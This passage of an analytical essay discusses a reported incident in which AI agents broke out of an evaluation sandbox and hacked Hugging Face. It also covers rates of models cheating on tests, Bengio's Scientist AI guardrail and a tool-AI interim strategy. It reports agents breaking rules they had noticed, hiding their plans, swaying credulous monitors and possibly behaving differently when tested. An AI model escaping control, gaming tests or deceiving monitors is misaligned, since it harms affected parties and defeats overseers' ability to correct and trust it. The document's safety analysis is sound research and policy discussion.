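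Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how often models try to cheat on its tests. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), gives the rates as 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In at least half of its cheating attempts, Sol had noticed the rule it was breaking.

That last finding is good evidence of misalignment, because a system that notices a rule and breaks it hasn't simply misunderstood its task. The Indian Express describes the agents' efforts to keep their plans secret, which are further evidence. Similar behaviour at four companies also supports this conclusion, since one careless laboratory can't explain it.

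Other facts show human error in setup and supervision. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test and asked the models to look for complicated ways to attack. The sandbox also had a security flaw. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue, but The Indian Express writes that nobody realised for two months what the agents were doing. Both accounts can be true if staff saw individual escapes but didn't understand what the agents were doing as a group.

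Some people think human error explains nearly everything. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objects that saying the model "went rogue" moves the blame from the company's experiment to the machine. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts most of the mitigating facts but still calls the attack misalignment. OpenAI wanted the models to do well on a test but didn't want them to attack another company to do so. People worried about misalignment had long predicted that AI systems would pursue their assigned tasks by means nobody wanted.

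A breach needs both an agent that tries to get out and a barrier that fails, so the two explanations are compatible. If agents try in 10% of runs and the barrier fails in 1% of those attempts, one run in 1,000 ends in a breach. Better training and better sandboxes could each halve this rate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats both as part of the explanation, and also discusses hard tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop. Barriers may fail more often as agents get better at hacking. Mowshowitz argues that this was the main difference in July, since earlier models had tried similar things and rarely succeeded.

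The incidents therefore raise the estimate of *m*ₐ, but they aren't enough to determine its value. They took place in tests, did limited damage, and came to light largely because companies chose to report them, so nobody knows how many there were among all the runs. OpenAI also limited METR's outside investigation to the week of the attack and gave the researchers only a few days at the company's offices. METR now wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would help separate the causes.

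The incidents also show how much the agentic route relies on supervisors. OpenAI has some of the world's best engineers, yet it missed or dismissed the warnings for weeks. A less skilled firm running equally capable agents would probably have a higher human risk *h*ₐ.

### Scientist AI

The AI systems METR used to help read the agents' writing were poor judges of it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous". A monitor that accepts a misbehaving agent's account of itself won't protect anyone, and Bengio's proposal is partly an attempt to build a monitor without this flaw.

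In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the incidents to how developers train their models. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then adjust them by trial and error, making behaviour that earned a reward more likely. He expects the misbehaviour to get worse as models improve, because a more capable system finds better ways to get what its training rewarded.

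*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without acting in it, as the alternative to such agents. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as combining goals, intelligence and affordances, the ways a system can affect the world. Their design limits goals and affordances while making the system as intelligent as possible.

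Bengio, Richardson and colleagues followed with a formal account in July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which begins with the training data. If a newspaper prints that a vaccine is safe, the system learns that the newspaper printed this on a certain date, and treats the vaccine's safety as an unknown that might explain why. It accepts only direct measurements, proofs and the like as facts. It would likewise treat a rogue agent's message that its actions are harmless as something the agent had written, to be explained along with everything else the agent did.

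The system then learns to estimate how probable each statement is, given all the data. Developers must never reward it for what happens after someone uses an answer. Drexler's conditional score does not reward an adviser for getting the client to accept its advice, but it still rewards advice that would lead to good results. Bengio and colleagues also remove the reward for good results, so the training gives the system no reason to prefer one future to another.

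As a guardrail, the system would estimate how likely a given harm is with and without an agent's proposed action, and would block the action if it raised the odds of harm by more than a set factor. Suppose a hospital has a 1% chance of a serious data leak this month, and letting an agent copy some files would raise it to 5%. The odds would go from 1:99 to 5:95, about five times as high, so a guardrail that allowed at most a doubling would block the copying.

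The developers' training might still produce a dangerous system by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this to

*C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems among all those that fit the data equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious plot would need the system to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a consistent way. If a plot took twenty such errors, each with an independent one-in-a-hundred chance, all twenty would occur together once in 10⁴⁰ cases. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in the training rewards the harmful pattern.

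The theorem's conclusion depends on those expectations, which nobody has tested on a large system. The twenty errors might share a cause, such as a hidden aim that training happened to produce, in which case they would not be independent. Bengio and colleagues argue that such systems would remain rare, but they admit that some of a system's beliefs might never appear in its stated reasoning. They have set out what the part that sorts reports from facts must do, but they haven't built it.

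The argument covers only misalignment in the predictor. It does not cover errors from too little data, people who misuse accurate predictions, or agents built from the predictor. Such an agent would be easy to build. A firm could ask the predictor which of a thousand actions would most increase its profits, take that action and ask again. The table therefore rates controlled access as "yes". In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio himself says that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands and needs strong governance.

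People would also have to choose which harms the guardrail checks for and how large an increase in risk it allows. If a company loses business each time the guardrail blocks an action, it will be tempted to raise the limit from a doubling of the odds of harm to a tenfold increase. Users might trust the guardrail so much that they stop watching the agents. Reliance on human safety is therefore "high", even though far fewer decisions need a person's attention than with tool AI.

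Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, which is technically demanding. If checking an action takes about as much computation as choosing it, the guardrail roughly doubles the computation needed to run the agent. LawZero, the nonprofit organisation Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but a firm that uses guardrails could still lose to a competitor whose agents run without them, so this route needs at least some coordination to make firms use guardrails.

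LawZero is far from matching the leading companies. It started with tens of millions of dollars, and in July it announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate the main components (LawZero, 2026). According to The Logic, its immediate aim is a guardrail that other companies can attach to their existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, predicts that LawZero will demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The case for Scientist AI still rests on theory, and the agents it would have to check are already in use.

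### Tool AI as an interim stage

Many people who favour tool AI don't want to keep it forever. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, published a tool AI scenario as part of its Existential Hope programme. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing economists, scientists and researchers at AI companies. They imagined a world in which powerful systems with limited agency provide many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence.

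Nearly every expert interviewed for the tool AI scenario preferred the future it describes, "at least for the near term". This surprised one reader, because only one of the 39 people who answered his survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents, though he added that his question had implied a permanent ban. A co-author of the scenario replied that people saw tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and might have reacted very differently to one "locked in forever". Both groups were small, and the experts had agreed to help with a project about tool AI, so neither group's answers show what the public or most researchers want.

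The co-author's reason was that tools preserve options. A country that uses tools can switch to agents later, once it has the laws and technical knowledge to manage them. Switching from agents to tools may be impossible, especially if the agent is a sovereign. Meanwhile, researchers can use the tools to study how to make agents safe.

But the interim has dangers of its own, so waiting pays only up to a point. Suppose agents would lead to catastrophe with a probability of 20% if people relied on them today, and 5% once researchers had finished their work. Waiting *n* years is worthwhile if

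(1 − *r*)ⁿ × 0.95 > 0.80,

where *r* is the yearly risk of catastrophe during the interim. If *r* is 1%, waiting is better as long as the research takes less than about 17 years. If *r* is 3%, the limit is between five and six years. A tool-based world that handles misuse badly can't afford a long interim, however safe the tools are.

A long interim could also leave people with less power to choose what comes next, because tools may replace much of their work. The Foresight Institute's scenario includes national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. The same reader thought this important because people could keep some income and influence without wages. But their influence would depend on who votes with the shares. Citizens who only receive a payment can lose it if the fund's managers or the government decide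 to end it.

The main objection to an interim stage is that it needs an agreed end. Dai described research assistants as a way to reach another, more definitive success story, and an interim stage built on tools also has to lead to a later stage. If governments haven't agreed what that stage is or when it starts, the interim will probably end when one of them decides it has waited long enough.

Nuclear testing shows how this can happen. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and had not agreed when the pause would end. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, with a large series of tests that it must have spent months preparing.

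Biologists did better with a pause that had a definite next step. In July 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until an international meeting could discuss the risks. At Asilomar in California the following February, the participants replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. They had an easier task than governments would have with AI, since they were a small community and little money was yet at stake.

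All the obvious ways to end an AI interim have problems. A fixed date is clear, but it may arrive before anyone knows how to make agents safe, and companies would spend the last year preparing to launch agents as soon as the ban ended. A vote among governments would let any country with a veto keep the ban for ever, or threaten to do so to win other concessions. The interim could instead end when agents pass a test, for example when outside evaluators find that fewer than one run in 100,000 involves an agent breaking a rule it has noticed. But a developer could train its agents to pass the test, and agents may behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

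Lifting the restriction on agents gradually would be less risky than lifting it all at once. Governments could first allow narrow agents where delay is most dangerous, as in the hospital network, and then allow more as evidence accumulated. Each decision would be smaller and easier to reverse. But companies could argue, case by case, that the next permission is only slightly broader than the last, until little of the original rule was left. Governments would have to agree at the start which kinds of agent stay forbidden until everyone accepts the evidence, and who may judge that evidence.
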